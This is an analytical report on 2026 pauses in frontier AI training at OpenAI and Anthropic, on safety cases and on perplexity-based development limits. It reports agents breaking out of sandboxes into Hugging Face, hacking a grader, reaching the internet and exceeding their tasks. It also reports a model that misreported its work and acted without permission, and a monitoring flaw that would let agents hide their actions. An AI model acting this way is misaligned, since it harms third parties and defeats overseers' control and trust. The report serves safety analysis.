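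The evidence on Astra's conduct looks stronger. OpenAI simulated the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of cases. No attempts in 50 cases, for example, would still be consistent with a true rate of nearly 6%. The simulation also tested for a failure OpenAI already knew about, and the long-horizon model had shown that new models can fail in new ways.

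### Eleven days in September

The widest pause followed an incident that did much less damage than the one in July. A research model in training gained limited access to the internet and used a public chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI contained the incident, but then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models.

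NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* dates it to 20 September and says that the halt lasted 11 days. The later date is almost certainly right, because NDTV and other reports say that training resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI's earlier promises help explain the scale of its response. In August it had described new network controls that no single failure was supposed to defeat. A month later a model got onto the internet anyway, so the company had reason to doubt its other defences too. OpenAI's agents had also recently exceeded their tasks while collecting data from US government websites, according to The Insider.

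OpenAI used the pause to let teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, and that OpenAI resumed training after fixing them and barring internet access. OpenAI resumed internal use of its most advanced models on the same day.

The ban on internet access is a clear and lasting change. The agents' attacks are weaker evidence, because they show only that OpenAI fixed the flaws those agents could find. OpenAI resumed training to produce stronger models, which might find other flaws. It would have to repeat the exercise as its models improve, and in November it said it does so continuously.

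Outsiders had little chance to assess any of this beforehand. Training had resumed three weeks before the news came out on 23 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

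In November the company introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. It shortens only the last step, because someone still has to notice the problem and decide to give the order.

### Giving up on GPT-6.1 Astra

During the September pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons in a *Wall Street Journal* report, quoted at length in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Jain said the new model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, continued with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

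OpenAI said that this model was not one of those whose training it had paused. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the cancellation a normal part of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. Both descriptions may be fair. A developer would have commercial reasons not to sell an agent that misreports its work, and the same fault makes the agent harder to supervise.

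The decision removed one product but did little to slow the development of others. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and use it for later GPT-6 models. By 10 November, OpenAI's *Safety* page listed GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Cyber, but its newest Astra model was still GPT-6 Astra.

### Ability or misbehaviour

Only one of the seven stops, the pause in some internal work on Astra, clearly began with a measurement of ability. Four others began with misbehaviour in real use or in tests. The remaining two, the two-week pause and the delay of the largest run, are harder to classify because in August OpenAI attributed them to the Hugging Face incident, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said its changes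 were not solely a response to the break-in.

The dates suggest that the two-week pause began as a response to misbehaviour. On 18 August OpenAI wrote about the pause in the past tense. If the two weeks were over by then, they had begun by 4 August, before the company concluded that Astra might be Critical. In September it said it had taken the same pause after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training systems. The results for Astra probably affected how strict the new rules became, and may have prolonged the delay to the largest run, but they are unlikely to have started the pause.

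OpenAI had based its thresholds on what models could do. Unlike Anthropic, it had a threshold for hacking, but in 2025 it had listed working autonomously for long periods and undermining safeguards as "research categories", for which it was still developing tests. Its models failed in those areas in 2026. OpenAI had also rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but its framework required it to minimise risks during development only once a model reached Critical.

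Greater ability can make the same misbehaviour more harmful. The models before the long-horizon one may have been just as willing to ignore a restriction, but they gave up, so they did little harm. The long-horizon model was skilled and persistent enough to carry out a break-in.

A model's ability is a poor predictor of its behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was a much better hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol and also much more likely to respect limits, while GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than Astra. A rule based only on hacking ability would probably have treated Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra alike, so OpenAI needed a separate test of behaviour to tell them apart.

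The two kinds of trigger also give different amounts of warning. A developer can measure hacking ability before anyone is harmed, though the result may be ambiguous. Real-world misbehaviour is hard to dispute, but the developer can only respond after it has happened. Tests of behaviour before release, like those that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, can give earlier warning if they resemble real use closely enough.

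### A safety case before each run

On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, instead of waiting for something to go wrong. Ideally, these documents would amount to safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases.

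*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. Applying safety cases to training mainly shifts the burden of proof. Under a threshold, training normally continues until a test gives a bad result, whereas under a safety case it stops unless the developer can make a convincing argument for continuing.

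An argument that a training run is safe might make three claims: the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, it could not get out if it did, and staff would stop it in time if it got out. In July all three would have proved false. In September the first two proved false, but staff did stop the model in time.

In a hypothetical example, a model tries to escape in one run out of 100, the sandbox fails in one attempt out of 20, and the monitors miss one escape out of ten. If these failures are independent, an undetected escape happens in one run out of 20,000. If whatever defeats the sandbox always defeats the monitors too, it happens in one run out of 2,000. A safety case therefore has to show that its layers fail independently, and the weakness that METR and Redwood found in the monitoring is a reason to doubt that they do.

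The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's guidelines. Developers would take steps to avoid rewarding a model for cheating, repeatedly use partly trained models to attack the sandbox, and monitor runs live with a system that can pause them automatically. They would also keep records that agents cannot alter, track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this recognition would block further progress.

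The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they would not stop a pretraining run or govern how staff use a finished model. Another problem is that the evidence available before a run comes from a weaker model than the run will produce, and developers cannot reliably predict new abilities. An argument that was sound on the first day might therefore be wrong by the last, however well it was documented. OpenAI's word "continuing" allows for repeated reviews during a run, which would help if they were frequent enough.

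OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the company's new processes and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to customers. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and the board's committee may oversee them. Both bodies are part of OpenAI, so the people who decide whether a safety case is good enough still work for or govern the organisation that wants to train the model.

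### Too little caution or too much

The blogger thezvi welcomed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra but thought models were coming out too fast, since GPT-6 Astra was not yet a month old. He was unsure whether OpenAI's plan for safety cases would be enough, but considered it far better than current practice if the company carried it out in full. He also wanted Anthropic to respond in kind by releasing no new large model until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic delayed a pretraining run in November, but said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

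The opposite complaint is that the pauses sacrificed too much for what they achieved. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Customers are affected too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. People who defend computer systems also have to wait for abilities that could help them. Anyone who gives as much weight to the benefits of AI as Andrew Ng did in 2023 will count all of this against a pause.

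The direct loss of training time was moderate. If the two-week pause and the 11-day pause covered the same training, that training stopped for 25 of the 92 days from July to September. OpenAI still released Astra in that period and several other models soon afterwards. In return, it found and repaired flaws in its systems, some of which its agents discovered only because the company had paused to look. On this evidence the pauses were worthwhile, although nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed how secure the repaired systems are.

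Competition is the more serious objection. As thezvi noted, the cancelled release left Anthropic, with its new Claude Opus 5.5, in a strong position at the top of the market. Pausing at one company also didn't reduce similar dangers at others, and Anthropic had found that its own models breached real systems during evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of having paused at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards, and proposed that they adopt common ones.

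## OpenAI's prediction-error figures and its proposed common limit

Common standards need a quantity that every developer can measure. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity in his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published OpenAI's figures, of a kind that developers normally keep secret. He had written in an earlier essay for OpenAI that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and he was now asking its rivals to accept a common limit. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that Sam Altman supported the proposal and thought such limits would help ensure safety and control.

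### What log-perplexity measures

Before each token of a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score the model, a developer takes text that was not in the training data and looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually followed. Log-perplexity is the mean of minus the logarithm of these probabilities:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

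Here N is the number of tokens, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model assigned to the actual tokens. A model that was always certain and right would have L = 0. Perplexity is e^L.

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.03. Raising the third probability from 0.1 to 0.2 would lower the log-perplexity to 0.80. Raising the first from 0.9 to 1 would lower it by less than 0.04. Most of the possible improvement is therefore in tokens to which the model gives low probabilities.

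OpenAI treats log-perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which developers usually calculate with natural logarithms. On that assumption, small differences add up quickly over a passage. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, or e^(−NL). When log-perplexity falls from 0.91 to 0.76, a typical 100-token passage becomes e^15 times more probable, which is about three million times. (With base-2 logarithms, it would be about 33,000 times.)

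The improvement per token is smaller than that number suggests. The typical probability of the right next token rises only from 40% to 47%, and the model would still have a chance of about one in 10³³ of producing the exact passage. But the average can also hide a larger change on some tokens. Computer code contains many tokens that any good model can predict, such as a closing bracket. If the models predicted 80 of the 100 tokens with certainty, the typical probability of the right token among the other 20 would roughly double, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

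### OpenAI's figures since GPT-3.5

Pachocki matched points on the scale with abilities that appeared around them. The two middle columns below follow from the log-perplexity by arithmetic.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive use of a chain of thought |
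| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Most of the argument depends on the third row. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year. When it switched to a model at about 0.76, answers to questions that some of its staff had long thought about began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks that deep learning research could change just as suddenly. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports his warning that many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession "as soon as 2027". He notes that simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years, so a model that was good at finding them might find many at once.

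The last row is a forecast that some unspecified new ability will appear. Pachocki writes that OpenAI may not be testing for it yet. The step from 0.76 to that range is about half as large as the step from GPT-4 to 0.76, and it may not take long. OpenAI says its loss fell much faster in 2026, mainly because of long-term research and investment in computing power and only partly because of automation. According to thezvi, OpenAI's chart also includes an internal model better than GPT-6.2.

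Equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in ability. Even a perfect model can't fully predict text, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is for OpenAI's data. If the floor is 0.50, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 27% of the removable error. If the floor is 0.65, the same step removes 64%. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki as expecting progress to look slower near the floor while smaller gains bring larger leaps in intelligence. Evenly spaced limits could therefore allow larger and larger leaps from one limit to the next.

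### A ceiling until monitoring improves

Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Once developers had agreed on a first limit, they would work towards a framework for later ones.

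Boaz Barak of OpenAI summarized the reasoning by saying that lower prediction error means a better model, that clever ideas reduce the error, and that better models are better at having clever ideas. Companies that race to repeat this cycle could end up with models they cannot monitor, align or control. Pachocki expects AI to help with monitoring and alignment too, but doubts that progress there will match the possible acceleration in pretraining. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well as models become more aware that they are being tested or trained.

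The Future of Life Institute suggested computing power as the measure for such a limit in 2023. Loss has an advantage over computing power because it also reflects improvements in training algorithms. Tenobrus, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thought perplexity was much better than computing power alone for this reason, though he was unsure it was exactly the right measure.

Developers can also predict whether a training run will break the limit. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller runs, and developers can measure the loss throughout training. A company that predicted 0.72 for its next model from small runs would know before it started that the run would break a limit of 0.75, and it could shorten the run or cancel it. Developers can't get such an early warning from tests of dangerous abilities. Under its first policy, Anthropic had to test partly trained models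 at intervals and hope that nothing dangerous appeared in between.

However, a developer who knows that the next model will reach 0.72 still doesn't know what it will be able to do. Pachocki concedes this about the earlier abilities, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime campaigner on the dangers of AI, said, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". In research on emergence, Snell and colleagues found that the loss at which an ability appears can change with the training data. So nobody can choose the first limit by calculating where danger begins. Anthropic had the same problem with its safety margin and eventually dropped the number.

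The choice of limit would also have commercial effects. OpenAI already has a model at about 0.76, so it would be in breach of a limit of 0.80. A limit of 0.75 would stop OpenAI almost immediately while its rivals caught up. Critics of the 2023 letter said the same about a pause at GPT-4, but this time OpenAI, which may be the first to stop, is proposing the limit itself.

Defining the milestone would take as much work as setting the number. A successor to chain-of-thought monitors could still miss a great deal, so developers would have to agree on what share of deliberately planted misbehaviour it must catch, and in which models. They could test it only on models below the limit, although its main use would be to monitor models beyond it.

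### Gains that leave the figure unchanged

Log-perplexity also misses the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning and post-training, which were a large part of recent progress. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's chart, pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over part of that period, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, METR's time horizon grew 61-fold, while log-perplexity, the measure that would govern the limit, hardly moved.

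If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit somewhat below GPT-4's 0.91, they could still have built reasoning models and agents and improved them for years without breaking it. They might even have improved them faster, since a company that cannot pretrain a better base model has more computing power left for post-training.

Pachocki replies that GPT-4 could already make good use of a chain of thought, and that later training drew this ability out. On that view, pretraining had produced the important ability by 2023, and the loss had fallen when it appeared. This is a reasonable account of where reasoning models came from, but it does little to support the proposed limit. People did not know in 2023 how much ability later training could draw out of a model with GPT-4's pretraining, and they don't know now for a model at 0.76. A limit on loss would not stop developers from drawing out that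 ability. The "other measurements" in the proposal are therefore very important, but Pachocki has not said what they would be.

The flat part of the curve may also be partly an artefact of measurement. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord has this concern about the graph's shape. thezvi doubts it but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out text.

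He also mentions a more specific worry about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for the change. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is cut into. A model that scores 0.91 on a 100-token passage has a total error of 91. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 95 longer tokens, an equally good model scores 0.96. A later model that scored 0.91 with the new tokenizer would look no better than GPT-4, although it would make the whole passage about 95 times more probable. An uncorrected change could therefore hide real progress in pretraining between 2023 and 2025. It could not explain why the models became so much better at long tasks, since METR measured that separately.

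### Does lower loss cause the leaps?

The link between loss and new abilities is also less certain than the table suggests. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but points out that the two would correlate anyway if everything about the models was improving over time. The model at 0.76 may also have had better post-training. To separate the effects of loss and post-training, OpenAI could apply the same post-training to base models with different losses and compare their results on the open problems. It has not published such a comparison.

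Doubts about perplexity long predate this proposal. In an online discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, a reader recalled the essayist Gwern's remark that GPT-3's impact "had nothing whatsoever to do with" its perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard test text. Gwern was complaining about people who looked at a smooth curve and missed what the model could do. Pachocki partly agrees, saying that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. He values it because progress on it has repeatedly come before abilities nobody had planned.

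PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites researchers at Google DeepMind who say that a low score does not prove accuracy. This is because perplexity rewards confidence as well as correct guesses. Suppose two models each choose between two tokens ten times. The first gives the right token a probability of 55% every time, so the token it rates as more likely is always correct, and its log-perplexity is 0.60. The second gives the right token a probability of 95% nine times and 5% once, so it makes one mistake, but its log-perplexity is 0.35.

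This is a good reason not to rank two similar models by perplexity alone, but a weaker objection to using perplexity to track one company's base models over several years. OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated, meaning that its confidence roughly matched its accuracy. In well-calibrated models, greater confidence usually comes with greater accuracy.

### Comparing one developer with another

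A common limit requires comparable figures, and OpenAI's come from a fixed sample of its own internal code. Other companies are unlikely to have trained on this code by accident, which is an advantage in a test, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that third parties cannot verify the numbers. Code is also a narrow sample of what models do, and Pachocki concedes that it is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3. He chose it because OpenAI relies most on its code figures.

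The choice of tokenizer can change a model's measured prediction error by more than years of progress do. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compares 19 language models from five families on Wikipedia text and finds that tokenization can change perplexity by up to 21.6%. A rise that large adds about 0.20 to log-perplexity, which is more than the difference between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. The effect could be smaller on code, but a common limit set to two decimal places would be meaningless unless companies corrected for differences between their tokenizers.

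Microsoft has shown that prediction error can be compared directly between companies. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base. OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data, and both companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman said the result was in the same range as that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in.

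This would be a useful test of Pachocki's theory. If loss determines a model's latent abilities, similar post-training should make MAI-2 about as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol. A large gap would show that two models with the same score can differ greatly in the abilities a limit is supposed to control.

Suleyman called Microsoft's access to OpenAI's data a special case and suggested bits per byte for wider comparisons. A byte is a fixed unit of stored text, usually one character in computer code. Bits per byte is a model's total error on a passage, converted to base-2 logarithms and divided by the number of bytes instead of tokens. If the passage above is 400 bytes long, a total error of 91 is 0.33 bits per byte, whether the tokenizer produces 95 tokens or 100. This solves the tokenizer problem, but companies would still need common test data.

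The choice of test data becomes harder once a limit depends on it. Developers normally want a low loss, but a developer near the limit would want a high one, and could leave text resembling the test out of its training data to make the model look weaker. A broad, secret test set would make this harder, but a trusted body would have to keep it. OpenAI's code would be a poor choice, because a company that trains on its own code probably has an advantage in predicting more of it. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* also suggests a strategic motive, since rivals who publish comparable figures would be accepting OpenAI as the industry's reference.

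Some uses of the figures do not require comparing companies. thezvi thinks the path from one model to the next within a family matters most at first. If one company's loss suddenly starts falling faster, outsiders can see the acceleration even if they cannot compare that loss with other companies'. The figures are therefore more useful now for pacing development than for setting a fixed ceiling.

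He and others therefore want Anthropic to publish its own series. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped other companies would follow OpenAI, and called perplexity a natural measure for many possible limits. Nathan Calvin suspected the full version of METR's report on Anthropic already contained equivalent numbers, but said he had no inside information. Anthropic may have a legal reason to wait, because it recently sold shares to the public and, as thezvi notes, American securities rules restrict what it can safely say until 14 December. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of abilities, but thezvi thinks it has not named a concrete alternative.

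### "People must remain in control of the future"

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the proposal a company position. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* sets out two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Altman had already written on 4 November that the need for human control "should ultimately constrain AI progress", according to ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

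The two principles can conflict. Suppose a company builds a monitor that reliably catches misbehaviour and shows that its next model is safe to train. The company could then continue under the second principle but might still have to stop under the first, because Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They want society to decide how far AI should exceed people, but they do not propose a way to make that decision.

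They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and want to use it alongside other evaluations. Perplexity fits the second principle better than the first, because a ceiling relative to people needs a human reference point and log-perplexity doesn't provide a meaningful one. A programmer might be much worse than a model at guessing the next token of a program and still understand better what the program should do. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman propose criteria based on monitorability, as Pachocki had. This postpones the harder question of how much smarter than people a model should be allowed to be.

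Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, lists three missing details: where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, and what would happen if a company did not.

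An inspector would need unusual access, because a company could break the limit with a model it never released. The inspector would have to know about every large training run and test models during training, on text the company had not seen. The inspector would also have to interpret the standards, which by the statement's own account will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". That judgment would matter a great deal in deciding whether a new monitor is good enough for a company to continue.

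Without a penalty, the agreement would be weakest when companies most wanted to break it. Published figures would help with OpenAI's complaint that it cannot tell what standards its rivals follow, but a company that stopped would still be at a disadvantage if a rival could cross the limit, sell a better model and lose only some of its reputation.

OpenAI also had few partners for a common limit. The Vanguard USA found no report that any other developer had agreed to Pachocki's proposal when it appeared. Microsoft supported publishing figures and supplied one of its own, but Suleyman did not promise to stop at any particular value. The Hindustan Times doubted whether rivals would accept a shared cap, particularly Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models.

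Dario Amodei welcomed the perplexity metric as a step towards a common measure of ability. According to Diario TI, he disagrees with OpenAI mainly about who should decide. OpenAI's plan relies on an agreement between laboratories and gives governments no specific role, whereas Amodei wants the limits written into law.

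## Anthropic's six-week training delay and the waiting period

Amodei called for legal limits after a campaign that began among AI company employees. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes their request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", where "automated" means that AI systems do the research themselves. The 2023 letter had instead demanded an immediate stop.

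Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined the employees' claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but were less sure how much this would speed up gains in ability or create severe risks. They recommended steps to prepare, but were not certain that the benefits of pacing AI development would outweigh the downsides.

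### Two reasons and three steps

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because models had become better at helping to build their successors. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

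The other reason was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and also tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This second worry depends on the first, because it assumes that the agents' abilities will keep growing quickly while their behaviour doesn't improve.

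Amodei wanted every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several similar cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. So containment failures were common across the industry, but these cases don't show how much harm a stronger swarm would do.

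He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

| Step | Who acts | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier company | Give outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries, with government support | Agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress |
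| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Cooperate where they can verify that the other side complies |

The evaluators, from organisations such as METR, would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei took the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier AI development.

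### What Anthropic held back

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the November essay's passage on the delay. Anthropic had since moved the start of pretraining from November to January to meet its new, higher standards, mainly by protecting the model's weights better and improving its alignment.

Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. But customers still got Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches, a blog critical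 of the company.

A separate rule bars staff from using a new model to build more capable ones during a 14-day waiting period. It covers any model that advances the frontier but exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the period.

Amodei wants Congress to require a much longer waiting period. As Lifland quotes the essay, it would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" and start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Amodei chose a waiting period because recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Companies have long used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, while a model that builds its successor without human involvement or understanding would be at the other extreme. A waiting period avoids having to decide which of the many tasks in between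 are too dangerous.

The speed limit is one of five principles Amodei proposes for a federal law. The others are risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and pacing of the frontier. Under his proposal, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

### How waiting slows the cycle

During a waiting period, developers do not use a newly finished model to build the next one. Research continues, but with help from older, weaker models.

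In an invented example, researchers need 120 days to build model B with the help of model A. Each new model doubles the speed of research. The table gives the days needed to build each model if researchers always use the best model they are allowed to use.

| Model | No waiting period | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| C | 60 | 67 | 90 |
| D | 30 | 37 | 60 |
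| E | 15 | 22 | 30 |
| F | 7.5 | 14.5 | 30 |
| Total | 232.5 | 260.5 | 330 |

The 14-day wait adds only seven days per model, since the older model does half as much work during the wait. Seven extra days matter little for model C but nearly double the time for model F. Under the 60-day wait, researchers can't yet use D while they build E and F, so they have to build both with C, and the steps stop getting shorter. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI is speeding up research most, and it would cause no delay if AI added nothing to research.

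People could also use the time to study a new model before it influences its successor. AI Futures Project adds that restricting which models may do AI research delays when a model could sabotage that research or align the next model to itself.

### Days, weeks and months

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project used their model of AI progress to estimate the effect of each measure. They looked at two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher works at the level of the best human researchers and fully automates AI research and development. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. For the pretraining delay, they gave a single figure for the arrival of dangerous capabilities in general.

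| Measure | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | |

These are medians from wide distributions, and Lifland stresses the uncertainty. The estimate for 60 to 90 days also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, and he calls both assumptions generous. A law that covered only models with significantly greater capabilities might have less effect, because a developer could make many small improvements that each fell below the threshold. The 14-day estimate requires Anthropic's experiment to last through the whole period of rapid self-improvement.

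The training delay has so little effect in the model because research continues, so the postponed run can use methods that have improved for six more weeks. The true effect may be larger than two or three days if some abilities need a fresh pretraining run. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, which uses a modified version of the same model, treats all AI progress as one continuous training run that never has to restart from scratch.

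Amodei was writing about competition when he called the six weeks "very substantial". If Anthropic were three months ahead of its rivals, releasing a model six weeks late would use up nearly half of that lead. Lifland's figure is for later milestones, and continuing research makes up most of the lost time before they are reached. A delay can therefore hurt the company's next product commercially and still have almost no effect on when AI becomes dangerous.

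That makes the six-week delay a poor way to slow AI down, though slowing AI was not its main purpose. If Anthropic had trained a much stronger model before securing its weights, thieves could have stolen the model, and no later waiting period would have bound them. The delay is better judged by whether the weights are harder to steal in January than they were in November, and Anthropic has not published evidence that would settle this.

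### Limits on research computing power

The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power companies use to make models more capable. Its proposal from the summer would require a company to devote at least 70% of its computing power to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research.

A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the company would have to publish the code and results from its safety share, with limited exceptions. The company could still use that share for capability research, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefits with every competitor. Auditors would check how the company used its chips. They would also have to stop it from training on its customers' data or buying AI-generated data from others, since either would let companies use ordinary sales to get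 around the limit.

How much such a limit slows progress depends on how far better software can make up for missing chips. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing power would make progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The reasoning leads to a formula for the slowdown, N:

N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

Here r is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and β measures how quickly further software improvements become harder to find. Progress slows only by the factor r if β is zero, and by a factor of ten if β is very large. With invented values of r = 4 and β = 1, progress slows by a factor N equal to the square root of 40, or about 6.3.

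A company with fewer chips needs better software to reach the same ability, so it has to find harder ideas and finds them more slowly. The slowdown is still less than tenfold, because the cut in chips probably reduces research effort by less than a factor of ten.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simpler model, in which halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of METR's time horizon. A doubling time of 131 days would become 262 days. The model assumes that finding better algorithms takes experiments that need computing power, which the paper calls contestable. If AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms without more chips, a limit on chips would slow progress much less.

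### Computing power or capability thresholds

Amodei puts more weight on capability thresholds, where government could block any model that passes one without matching improvements in safety and security. Thresholds don't restrict developers until a model reaches one, and they are tied directly to what a model can do. But they require tests with clear results, which Anthropic did not get for Claude Opus 4.

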